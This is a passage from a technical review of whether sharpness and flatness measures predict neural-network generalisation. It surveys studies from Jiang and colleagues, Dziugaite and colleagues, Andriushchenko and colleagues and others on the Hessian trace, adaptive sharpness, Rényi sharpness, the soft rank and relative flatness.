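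Four models are too few for a firm conclusion. They can be ordered in 24 ways, four of which give a τ of at least 0.67, so a measure unrelated to test error would do this well one time in six. With 56 independent models, such a measure would usually have a τ within about 0.2 of zero.

### Ten thousand small image networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 generalisation measures. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three options each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, giving 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and further networks trained on SVHN brought the total number of networks to more than 10,000.

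Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of steps instead, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap, which they defined as test error minus training error. This gap is almost the same as test error here because nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99 per cent.

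The measure of sharpness here is finite-scale, not the trace or λmax. It is based on the size of perturbation that raises a network's training error to 10 per cent, and a network that tolerates only a small perturbation counts as sharp. The most successful version scales each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes.

A measure can get a high τ by reflecting a single training choice. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one choice, then averaged it over the groups and then over the seven choices. This average, which they call Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

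| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with the weights' overall size | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sensitivity to random noise, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
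| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, and a layer's spectral norm is the most the layer can stretch a signal. Relative sharpness put 74 per cent of pairs in the right order and had a positive average τ for each of the seven choices. This is good evidence for sharpness, because a single number computed from the training data moved in the right direction under seven different changes.

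It is less clear how much sharpness helps predict test error when we already know how a network was trained. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks using conventional wisdom about training, such as the belief that higher learning rates and smaller batches lead to smaller generalisation gaps.

| Training choice | τ for relative sharpness | τ for the conventional order |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
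| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

The second column averages 0.516 and the third 0.588, so the seven rules of thumb do slightly better than sharpness. The rules come from long experience with test results, whereas sharpness needs no test data. But the scores for learning rate and weight decay are similar, so sharpness could merely reflect these settings, which may affect the generalisation gap in other ways.

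Jiang and colleagues measured how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two of the training choices are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, relative sharpness scored at least 0.054, which was the best result of any measure but is still a small amount of information.

### Averages can hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should judge a measure by its worst setting rather than by its average across settings. A measure that is always right in 95 settings and always wrong in five others has an excellent average, but any theory that explains generalisation by this measure is wrong in those five settings.

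They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and used them to test 24 measures. Each setting changed one thing, such as the number of layers from two to three, and kept everything else fixed. They trained networks from ten random starts before the change and ten after it, which gave 100 pairs to compare. They discarded settings in which the difference in the generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width.

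Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction for every pair of networks in at least one setting. One of the better measures was a form of flatness from PAC-Bayes bounds, which adds random noise in proportion to each weight. It worked well for some networks when depth increased from three layers to four, but failed completely when it increased from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

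On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average. Jiang and colleagues had found a τ of 0.896 for depth with a closely related measure. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite's did, so the choice of networks may account for much of the difference.

The worst-case standard is severe, because a measure fails if it does badly in just one of hundreds of settings. All 24 measures failed, so the results are no reason to prefer any of them to sharpness. A measure that works in 90 per cent of settings might be good enough for someone who only wants to choose between networks, but anyone who claims that flatness causes generalisation has to explain the other 10 per cent.

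Dziugaite and colleagues also show how a measure can be informative about test error without being a cause of it. A support vector machine separates two classes with the plane that lies furthest from the nearest training points. It finds this plane by choosing the smallest weights that meet a fixed margin requirement, so the size of the weights shows how well separated the classes are and gives a valid bound on the test error. But multiplying the weights by ten after training would loosen the bound without changing any prediction.

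Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without affecting generalisation, but sharpness may still help predict generalisation in networks that come straight from training.

### Changing the optimiser

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the optimiser can break the correlation. They used the box-search sharpness of Keskar and colleagues and reduced the image data to two classes. They added varying numbers of deliberately mislabelled images to the training data to produce networks with very different test accuracies. Every network classified the correctly labelled training images perfectly, but those trained with more mislabelled images did worse on new images.

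With ordinary SGD, flatter networks generally generalised better, although the points were widely scattered. In a small network with two hidden layers, this correlation no longer held under Adam or under Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that explicitly searches for flat regions, even though test accuracy was about the same as with SGD. Measures based on Hessian eigenvalues failed in a similar way. In ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, switching to Adam weakened the correlation less.

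The use of wrong labels also makes the positive result for SGD less convincing. Jiang and colleagues warn that varying the amount of random labelling changes the dataset artificially, so a correlation found this way may not apply to ordinary training. Extra wrong labels could increase both sharpness and test error without one causing the other.

Zhang and colleagues also followed one network for 1,000 epochs after it first fitted all its training data at epoch 140. Its sharpness kept falling even though its classifications stayed the same. At epoch 639, they rescaled the layers by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness jumped but soon fell again as training continued. This supports Granziol's reply to Dinh and colleagues that normal training does not produce such unbalanced weights.

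As an alternative to sharpness, Zhang and colleagues propose the probability that randomly chosen weights would give the same classifications as the trained network. Rescaling cannot change this probability, and it tracked test accuracy almost equally well under all three optimisers. However, they had to estimate it from a theory of infinitely wide networks, and the estimate can require a lot of computation.

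Other kinds of measure have these problems too. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and found that the path norm could change greatly while test error barely changed. Switching from SGD to Adam could reduce the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back up to at least 100,000.

Zhang and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes measure that depends on how much noise the weights tolerate. It was less sensitive to the optimiser, but its value was almost the same on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

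### Large transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not affect, predicts test error better in larger and more modern networks. In their main version, they let each weight change by up to a fraction ρ of its own size and searched for the largest rise in loss on a batch of 256 training examples. They computed it with and without normalising the logits. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and ranked them by test error. Using the generalisation gap instead gave similar results.

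They studied four collections of large models:

- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. These differed in weight decay, dropout, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and stochastic depth (random skipping of layers), and had test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent.
- Vision transformers first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
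- 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. All but the original were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seeds.

The table gives τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, with ρ = 0.002 for the image models and 0.0005 for BERT. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of objects and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs. HANS tests whether a language model relies on superficial cues, such as shared words.

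| Models | Test data | τ, ordinary logits | τ, normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, from scratch | ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| Vision transformers, from scratch | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet-21k first | ImageNet | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-R | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-A | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| BERT | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
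| BERT | HANS, word-overlap part | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Most of the correlations are close to zero or negative. A τ of −0.42 means the flatter network had the higher test error in 71 per cent of pairs. For the transformers trained from scratch, normalising the logits removed this negative correlation, so differences in output scale probably explain much of it. But for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, normalising made the correlation more negative, so normalisation is not a general solution.

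One version of adaptive sharpness, the average rise in loss under random perturbations with normalised logits, did much better on the transformers trained from scratch. Its τ was 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet and positive on all five alternative test sets. The ImageNet values are almost as high as the best overall τ in the study by Jiang and colleagues. This result deserves more weight than Andriushchenko and colleagues give it when they conclude that none of their settings supports the flat minima hypothesis. But on ImageNet, the same measure had a negative τ for the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k (−0.11 to −0.25) and for CLIP (−0.03 to −0.21).

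The BERT result on MNLI is weak evidence either way, because all 50 copies had nearly the same accuracy. HANS is a better test because the copies' errors on its word-overlap part ranged from about 45 to 95 per cent. Sharpness did not predict which copies had lower error there.

Many of the ImageNet models had not reached zero training error, so much of their worst-case sharpness may come from the slope of the loss rather than its curvature, as it does at (1, 0) in the saddle example. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well λmax predicts test error.

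### Smaller networks close to a minimum

To study networks closer to a minimum, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with a training error of at most 1 per cent. They varied the learning rate, SAM's radius, the data augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. This time they also measured ordinary sharpness, which doesn't adjust for the size of the weights. The table shows τ between each measure and test error, at the smallest radius for that measure. The radius here limits the length of the whole perturbation rather than the largest change to any weight.

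| Measure | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| Ordinary, worst case | 0.17 | −0.59 |
| Adaptive, average | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Adaptive, worst case | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| Adaptive, average, normalised logits | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Adaptive, worst case, normalised logits | 0.19 | −0.21 |

The measures in the first two rows are the most relevant to the trace and λmax, which they reflect at small radii near a minimum. Both measures had a weak positive correlation with test error in the ResNets and a clear negative one in the vision transformers.

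Adjusting sharpness for the size of the weights did not improve the predictions by itself. In the ResNets, it turned a weak positive correlation into a negative one, and normalising the logits as well only brought the correlation back to its original level. Sensitivity to rescaling is a flaw in ordinary sharpness, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor predictions here.

The radius ρ also affects the correlation and can change its sign. For ordinary average sharpness, the largest radius gave a τ of 0.28 in the ResNets and −0.08 in the transformers, both better than at the smallest. In the ResNets, τ for the version of adaptive sharpness that limits each weight's change separately rose from −0.36 at ρ = 0.001 to 0.26 at ρ = 0.008. With normalised logits, it fell from 0.30 to −0.04 over the same range.

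Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, but the correlation weakened or reversed when they compared all the ResNets together. To see how it can reverse, suppose two networks trained with augmentation have sharpness 6 and 8 and test errors of 4 and 5 per cent, and two trained without it have sharpness 2 and 3 and errors of 7 and 8 per cent. The sharper network has the higher error within each group but the lower error in all four pairs that mix the groups, so Kendall's τ over the six pairs is (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33.

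For the vision transformers, the correlation between sharpness and test error was not strongly positive even within groups. Many of these networks had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold.

### The learning rate as a common cause

Adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose in both kinds of CIFAR-10 network, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. Earlier work had shown the same for the trace and λmax, so sharpness still varies with the learning rate even when it is made independent of rescaling.

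The learning rate could explain why the correlation between sharpness and test error changes sign. High learning rates tend to produce flatter networks. When a ResNet trains from scratch, they also often improve test accuracy, so flatter networks tend to be more accurate. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate moves it further from the features it learned from a much larger dataset, which help it with unusual images. This, rather than flatness itself, may be why the flatter versions of CLIP do worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

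The learning rate also weakens the evidence from Jiang and colleagues, who found that sharpness predicted the effects of batch size, learning rate and weight decay well. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in training, just as the learning rate does. The three successful predictions may therefore largely reflect the same effect.

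### Why the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model to argue that no measure of sharpness can work for all data. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are weights, and adds up the results. If the size of each perturbation depends suitably on the weights, average sharpness is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest of them.

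For example, both sets of coefficients below give an output of 1 for the input (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so either would fit a training example with that input and a target of 1.

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The first solution has lower average sharpness, and the second has lower worst-case sharpness. The first is the better guess if only a few inputs affect the true answer, while the second is better if all the inputs matter about equally. Curvature alone cannot show which case applies to the data.

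The scaling of the perturbations also matters. The usual form of adaptive sharpness differs from the first average only in this scaling, but its average is proportional to the sum of squares, so it favours the second solution.

These formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance over the training set. That can't be exactly true when there are fewer examples than inputs, which is when many different solutions fit the data. But the formulas' predictions were still good in an experiment with 200 trained networks, each with 200 inputs, 90 per cent of them irrelevant. The suitably scaled trace closely matched the sum of absolute values and had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss, higher than the ordinary trace had. The scaled λmax could rank the networks in the opposite order.

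The scaled trace worked because Andriushchenko and colleagues knew that most inputs were irrelevant and chose a measure suited to that fact. Researchers rarely know this much about image or text data.

### Direct tests of the trace and λmax

Few of these studies use the Hessian itself. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) used a close substitute, the Fisher information matrix, which for cross-entropy equals the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian. They trained three kinds of small network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the training-set size, batch size, learning rate and weight decay.

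The trace had a τ of 0.28 with the generalisation gap, and λmax had a τ of 0.08, barely better than guessing. A different summary of the same eigenvalues, which also uses the weight-decay coefficient, reached 0.84. The eigenvalues therefore contain useful information that the trace and λmax mostly leave out, although some of the improvement may come from including the weight decay.

The comparison combines three image sets and three training-set sizes, which strongly affect the generalisation gap. Ranking networks across these settings is harder than ranking networks trained on the same data, so a low τ here doesn't rule out a higher τ within one dataset.

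The best result for the ordinary Hessian trace comes from language models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing words in artificially generated text. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and compare models that had almost reached it. The supply of new text was unlimited, so there was almost no generalisation gap to measure, and they instead tested how well the models' internal features worked for other tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical structure of a sentence.

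In one comparison, two transformers with 235 million weights had the same pretraining loss of 3.20. The one trained normally had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and reached 55.7 per cent accuracy on the new task. The other, trained with an extra objective designed to make its features less useful, had a trace of 19.3 and reached 50.2 per cent.

Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones also had a smaller trace and higher accuracy. As size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. With longer training, the trace kept falling after the pretraining loss had levelled off, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one kind of text and 4.0 points on another.

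Two of the problems that affect the trace elsewhere do not arise for these models. They all predict nearly the correct probabilities, so one cannot be flatter than another just because it is more confident. Their prediction errors also average to almost zero, so the residual term nearly vanishes and negative curvature has little effect. This may be why the trace worked so well, and suggests the trace is more useful when comparing models whose predictions are almost identical.

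The experiments do not show that flatness caused the improvement. The extra objective could have increased the trace as a side effect of damaging the features, and model size and training time affect many things besides curvature. Liu and colleagues also note that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text was computationally infeasible.

Liu and colleagues offer a reason why training would reduce the trace. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word, so the gradient from each batch stays noisy after the loss has levelled off. At a minimum of the loss, this noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. They prove that, for small learning rates, SGD then drifts along the set of minima towards a lower trace. They trained their models with AdamW, which the theorem does not cover.

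In one toy case, they also prove that flatness picks out the useful features. A one-layer transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can either count the brackets or combine many random features. The flattest perfect solutions count the brackets, and the counting features also work on strings with unequal numbers of left and right brackets. However, this transformer has no biases, and in the XOR problem, adding biases allowed a network that only memorises to be as flat as one that learns the rule.

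## Measures designed to replace the trace and the top eigenvalue

The trace and λmax can fail to track generalisation because of negative eigenvalues, the scale of the weights, or the confidence of the predictions, and because they describe the loss only very close to the weights. The Frobenius norm stops negative eigenvalues from cancelling positive ones, adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling of the weights, and logit normalisation limits the effect of confidence. Newer proposals combine sharpness with a second quantity, measure the loss further from the weights, or use all the eigenvalues.

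### Pairing sharpness with complexity

The PAC-Bayes bound in the first section depends on both sharpness and the size of the weights, but Jiang and colleagues found little benefit from combining the two in one formula. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the formula was losing information, so they kept sharpness and complexity as separate numbers and compared only pairs of networks in which one was lower on both. A pair is a contradiction if that network has the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would produce contradictions in half of the pairs.

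Their trace and λmax come from the adaptive Hessian, which is scaled by the size of the weights, so rescaling a ReLU network cannot explain why these two measures fail here.

Cheng and colleagues' measures of complexity include the weight norm, which is the length of the vector of all the weights, and the function norm, which depends only on the network's outputs. To compute the function norm, they run the network on a fixed set of images, subtract each image's mean logit from its logits (which does not affect the probabilities), and take the square root of the sum of the squared results.

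They also replace the trace with a finite-scale version,

[average of L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)] / σ²,

where each weight wᵢ receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|. As σ shrinks to zero, this approaches half the adaptive trace. The main results use σ = 0.5, so the noise typically changes a weight by about half its size.

For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser, Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left at least 24 for each combination. The table shows the percentage of contradictions for eight of the twelve combinations. The first five used CIFAR-10 and the last three used CIFAR-100.

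| Network and optimiser | Trace, weight norm | Finite-scale trace, weight norm | Trace, function norm | Finite-scale trace, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, SGD | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 3.6 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, AdamW | 42.5 | 10.5 | 32.5 | 6.0 |
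| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8 | 7.0 | 40.6 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, AdamW | 24.5 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, trained with SGD, the trace and weight norm together did no better than guessing. Replacing only the trace with its finite-scale version cut contradictions to 3.4 per cent, and replacing only the weight norm with the function norm cut them to 4.1 per cent. The choice between trace and λmax mattered much less. For VGG13 without batch normalisation and with the weight norm, replacing λmax with its finite-scale version cut contradictions from 59.0 to 5.6 per cent.

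### Where the information was lost

The success of the function norm suggests that differences in confidence had hidden useful information in the trace. Cheng and colleagues also tested each measure alone on every pair of the same ResNet18 networks. The function norm was wrong for 16.2 per cent of pairs and the trace for 63.4 per cent, which means that the network with the smaller trace usually had the larger generalisation gap.

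These figures also determine how often the two measures agree. If a is the share of pairs that both rank correctly and b is the share that both rank wrongly, then a − b = 1 − 0.634 − 0.162 = 0.204. The contradiction rate is b/(a + b) = 0.041, so a + b is about 0.22. The two measures therefore disagree on about 78 per cent of pairs, and the method makes no prediction for those pairs.

In those pairs, the flatter network has larger outputs, as it would if confidence were making it flat. Using the function norm excludes these pairs and leaves those in which the flatter network also has smaller outputs, so its flatness is less likely to come from confidence. By the same calculation, the trace is right in about 94 per cent of the pairs that the function norm gets wrong.

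The finite-scale trace depends less on being combined with another measure. Alone, it is wrong for 19.1 per cent of pairs, and it agrees with the function norm on about two-thirds of them. The earlier one-weight classifier shows why a larger scale can improve prediction. As its weight w rises from 2 to 10, half the adaptive curvature falls from 0.21 to 0.0023, but the finite-scale trace at σ = 0.5 increases from 0.22 to 0.25. At both weights, the noise makes w negative in about one in 44 draws, which makes a correct answer wrong. The curvature at w = 10 is too local to reflect these errors.

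Some of the failures have causes other than confidence. With AdamW, the trace still had 18 to 44 per cent contradictions across the four kinds of CIFAR-10 network when used with the function norm, while the finite-scale trace had 3.6 to 6.7 per cent. For these networks, the scale of the perturbations mattered more than the choice of complexity measure.

Generalisation in the WideResNet without batch normalisation remains unexplained. All sixteen pairs of measures that Cheng and colleagues tried had contradiction rates of at least 27.7 per cent. The function norm alone was wrong in 29.1 per cent of comparisons, so adding sharpness hardly helped. A shortage of networks is unlikely to be the reason, since 47 of the 48 trained networks met the loss threshold. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would solve the problem or a third factor is missing.

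Another objection is that the function norm could predict the gap without predicting test error, because growing confidence can widen the gap without adding test errors. This objection applies less to the finite-scale trace paired with the weight norm, but that pair works poorly when networks of different kinds are pooled. Across six groups from two datasets, it had 30.7 per cent contradictions, compared with 2.7 per cent for the finite-scale trace paired with the function norm.

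Other researchers have tested finite-scale sharpness, though not this exact version. The relative sharpness measure that did best in Jiang and colleagues' study also used finite perturbations. In the ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues, one form of adaptive sharpness worked better at a larger radius without logit normalisation, but worse with it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) compares training methods on a small vision transformer for CIFAR-100. Among networks with the same gap in accuracy, those trained with SpecSAM, a form of SAM based on the spectral norm, were almost always sharper at a finite radius. Finite-scale sharpness can therefore differ between training methods even when the accuracy gap is the same.

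### Rényi sharpness

The trace depends only on the average eigenvalue, and λmax is just the largest one. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) argue that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread across directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a small change in the data may move the weights along a steep direction.

They divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, then compute the Rényi entropy of the shares,

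E = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

where α is a positive number other than 1. Rényi sharpness is −E, and a lower value counts as flatter. With α = 0.5, it simplifies to −ln[(Σᵢ√λᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ].

| Eigenvalues | Trace | λmax | Rényi sharpness, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 49, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 49 | −0.65 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 100 | −1.39 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | −1.39 |

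The even spectrum in the first row has the lowest possible value for four eigenvalues, and the uneven one in the second row counts as sharper. The third row has the same value as the first because multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves the shares unchanged.

This invariance solves part of the scale problem. Zhang, Sun and Liu usually compute the measure for one layer at a time, and rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the result because it multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor. Growing confidence also leaves the measure unchanged to the extent that it shrinks all the eigenvalues proportionally. But the measure ignores the overall amount of curvature, which was the basis of the original argument for flat minima, so four eigenvalues of 100 count as flatter than a single eigenvalue of 0.01.

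Rescaling individual neurons can still change a layer's Rényi sharpness. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each contributing an eigenvalue of 1. Dividing one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 raises its eigenvalue to 100. The layer's Rényi sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.18, but the network computes the same function.

The definition assumes a minimum with only positive eigenvalues. In practice, Zhang, Sun and Liu replace negative eigenvalues with their absolute values, and justify the replacement by noting that the negative eigenvalues are usually tiny. This prevents cancellation but treats downward curvature as upward curvature, so the saddle in the last row of the table looks as flat as the first row. Locality is still a problem because the measure uses only derivatives at one point.

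They also prove two generalisation bounds. In the more direct one, the Rényi entropy appears in the term

√((−½E + ln(2√N/δ) + C) / (2(N − 1))),

where N is the number of training examples, C is a constant and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives little reason to expect a strong effect. The entropy of n eigenvalues lies between 0 and ln n, so for a layer with a million weights, ½E is at most 6.9. With 50,000 training examples, the largest possible change in Rényi sharpness would move the bound by less than 0.01.

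Zhang, Sun and Liu found that Rényi sharpness had a stronger Kendall correlation with the generalisation gap than the trace, the SAM measure or adaptive sharpness did. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and ResNets on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay.

However, they plot results for whichever α gave the highest correlation, so they chose it after seeing the gaps. They did the same for the radius in the two SAM measures, but the trace has no setting to tune. A rule that sets α to 0.5 or 1.5 based on the shape of the spectrum agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use this rule to fix α before looking at the gaps.

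The paper that introduced Rényi sharpness also presents a training method, RSAM. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer residual network reached 75.71 per cent accuracy with RSAM, 75.20 with adaptive SAM and 74.86 with plain SAM. These results are weak evidence for the measure, because RSAM replaces the Hessian with squared gradients and does not compute the eigenvalues. No group besides its authors seems to have tested Rényi sharpness.

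### The soft rank

The soft rank comes from statistical theory. For a Hessian with eigenvalues λᵢ and a weight-decay coefficient c, it is

tr(H(H + cI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + c),

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue much larger than c adds almost 1 and an eigenvalue much smaller than c adds almost nothing, so the soft rank roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights more than the weight decay does. Moody had proposed a similar quantity in 1991 as the effective number of parameters.

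Shoham and colleagues derive its link to generalisation from the Takeuchi information criterion, a classical formula for the expected gap. With one weight, the argument is short. Let C be the variance of the loss gradient from one example to another, and n the number of examples. The average gradient then has variance C/n, which shifts the minimum by a random amount with variance C/(nH²), where H is the curvature. This shift raises the test loss by ½H × C/(nH²) = C/(2nH) on average and lowers the training loss by the same amount. The gap is therefore C/(nH), and with many weights it becomes

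expected gap ≈ tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

If the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and the errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of the outputs, then C equals H. Weight decay adds c to every eigenvalue of H before inversion, so the expected gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n.

This result conflicts with the simple argument for flat minima in the first section, which assumed that the training and test surfaces are shifted by the same amount at sharp and flat minima. Here, the weights are closer to their best values in directions with higher curvature. Without weight decay, this smaller shift exactly offsets the larger increase in loss that higher curvature causes for a given shift, so each direction adds 1/n to the gap regardless of its curvature.

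The soft rank can therefore order solutions very differently from the trace and λmax. With c = 0.01, a single eigenvalue of 10 gives a soft rank of about 1, while 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 give 500. The trace is 10 in both cases, and λmax is 1,000 times larger in the first case.

At a fixed trace, a more even spectrum lowers Rényi sharpness but raises the soft rank, so the two measures rank solutions by flatness in opposite orders. Harwani's two XOR networks provide a test, since both have a trace of 6 and at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. In the memorising network all 100 are equal. This is the most even spectrum possible, so the network as a whole has the lowest possible Rényi sharpness and the highest possible soft rank. The generalising network is therefore flatter only by the soft rank. One artificial task cannot settle which measure is better, but it shows that an even spectrum can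 be a sign of memorisation.

The soft rank also depends less on the scale of the weights. In the two-weight example with c = 0.01, rescaling from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the trace fiftyfold but raises the soft rank only from 0.998 to almost exactly 1. Shoham and colleagues add that rescaling usually moves the network away from the minimum of the loss plus the weight-decay penalty, so training would not reach the rescaled network.

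The experiments use the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so these cause no problem there. But the theory also assumes that the training set is large, whereas modern networks often have more weights than training examples. Like Rényi sharpness, the soft rank is a local measure.

Overconfidence is a more serious limitation. When the predicted probabilities are wrong, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a factor that is roughly the average squared prediction error divided by the uncertainty in the predictions. If a two-class network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, and is right on every training example but only 95 per cent of test examples, this factor is about 0.01 on the training data and 5 on the test data. The two values differ so much that the training data cannot provide the correction.

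In the small networks described earlier, the soft rank predicted generalisation much better than the trace and λmax, with a Kendall τ of 0.84. A related measure, ½Σᵢ ln(1 + λᵢ/c), reached 0.82, so the exact formula may matter less than limiting the influence of the largest eigenvalues. Using the full matrix takes a lot of computation, but a version that approximates it in blocks still scored 0.78, and one that uses only its diagonal scored 0.68.

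The correlation weakened as networks became more overfitted, as the theory predicts. The tests covered only three small architectures, so they do not show that the soft rank works for large transformers. The soft rank is an old quantity, but no independent group seems to have repeated this comparison.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced relative flatness, the single-layer measure from the grokking experiments described earlier. They treat everything before that layer as a function that turns an input x into features φ(x). If W is the layer's weight matrix, then for any matrix A,

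W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ.

Changing the features by Aφ therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. If the loss barely rises when the weights change in this way, it also barely rises when the features change slightly. The network should then do well on new examples whose features are close to those of the training examples and whose labels are the same.

Relative flatness is

κ = Σₛ Σₜ (wₛ·wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ),

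where wₛ is row s of W and Hₛₜ is the block of second derivatives between rows s and t. In the two-weight example, the measure for the second layer is x₂² × 2x₁², which is 2 everywhere on the valley x₁x₂ = 1. It is unaffected by rescaling, whether of whole layers or of single neurons.

For the last layer of a classifier, the logits are linear in the weights, so the residual term is zero and that layer's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. But confidence can still distort relative flatness, which for the one-weight classifier equals the adaptive curvature and so shrinks as confidence grows. The measure also uses derivatives at only one point and covers only one layer.

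Besides the earlier assumptions about labels and representative features, the link to generalisation requires noise-free labels and a network at a local minimum. Han and colleagues stress that a flat network may fail to generalise if its features are not representative.

The worst-case guarantee is very weak in high dimensions. It improves with the number of training examples N as N^(−2/(4 + m)), where m is the number of features. With 512 features, as in a standard ResNet-18, this factor is about 0.96 for 50,000 examples. Petzka and colleagues expect real data to be much easier than the worst case, but this does not follow from the theorem.

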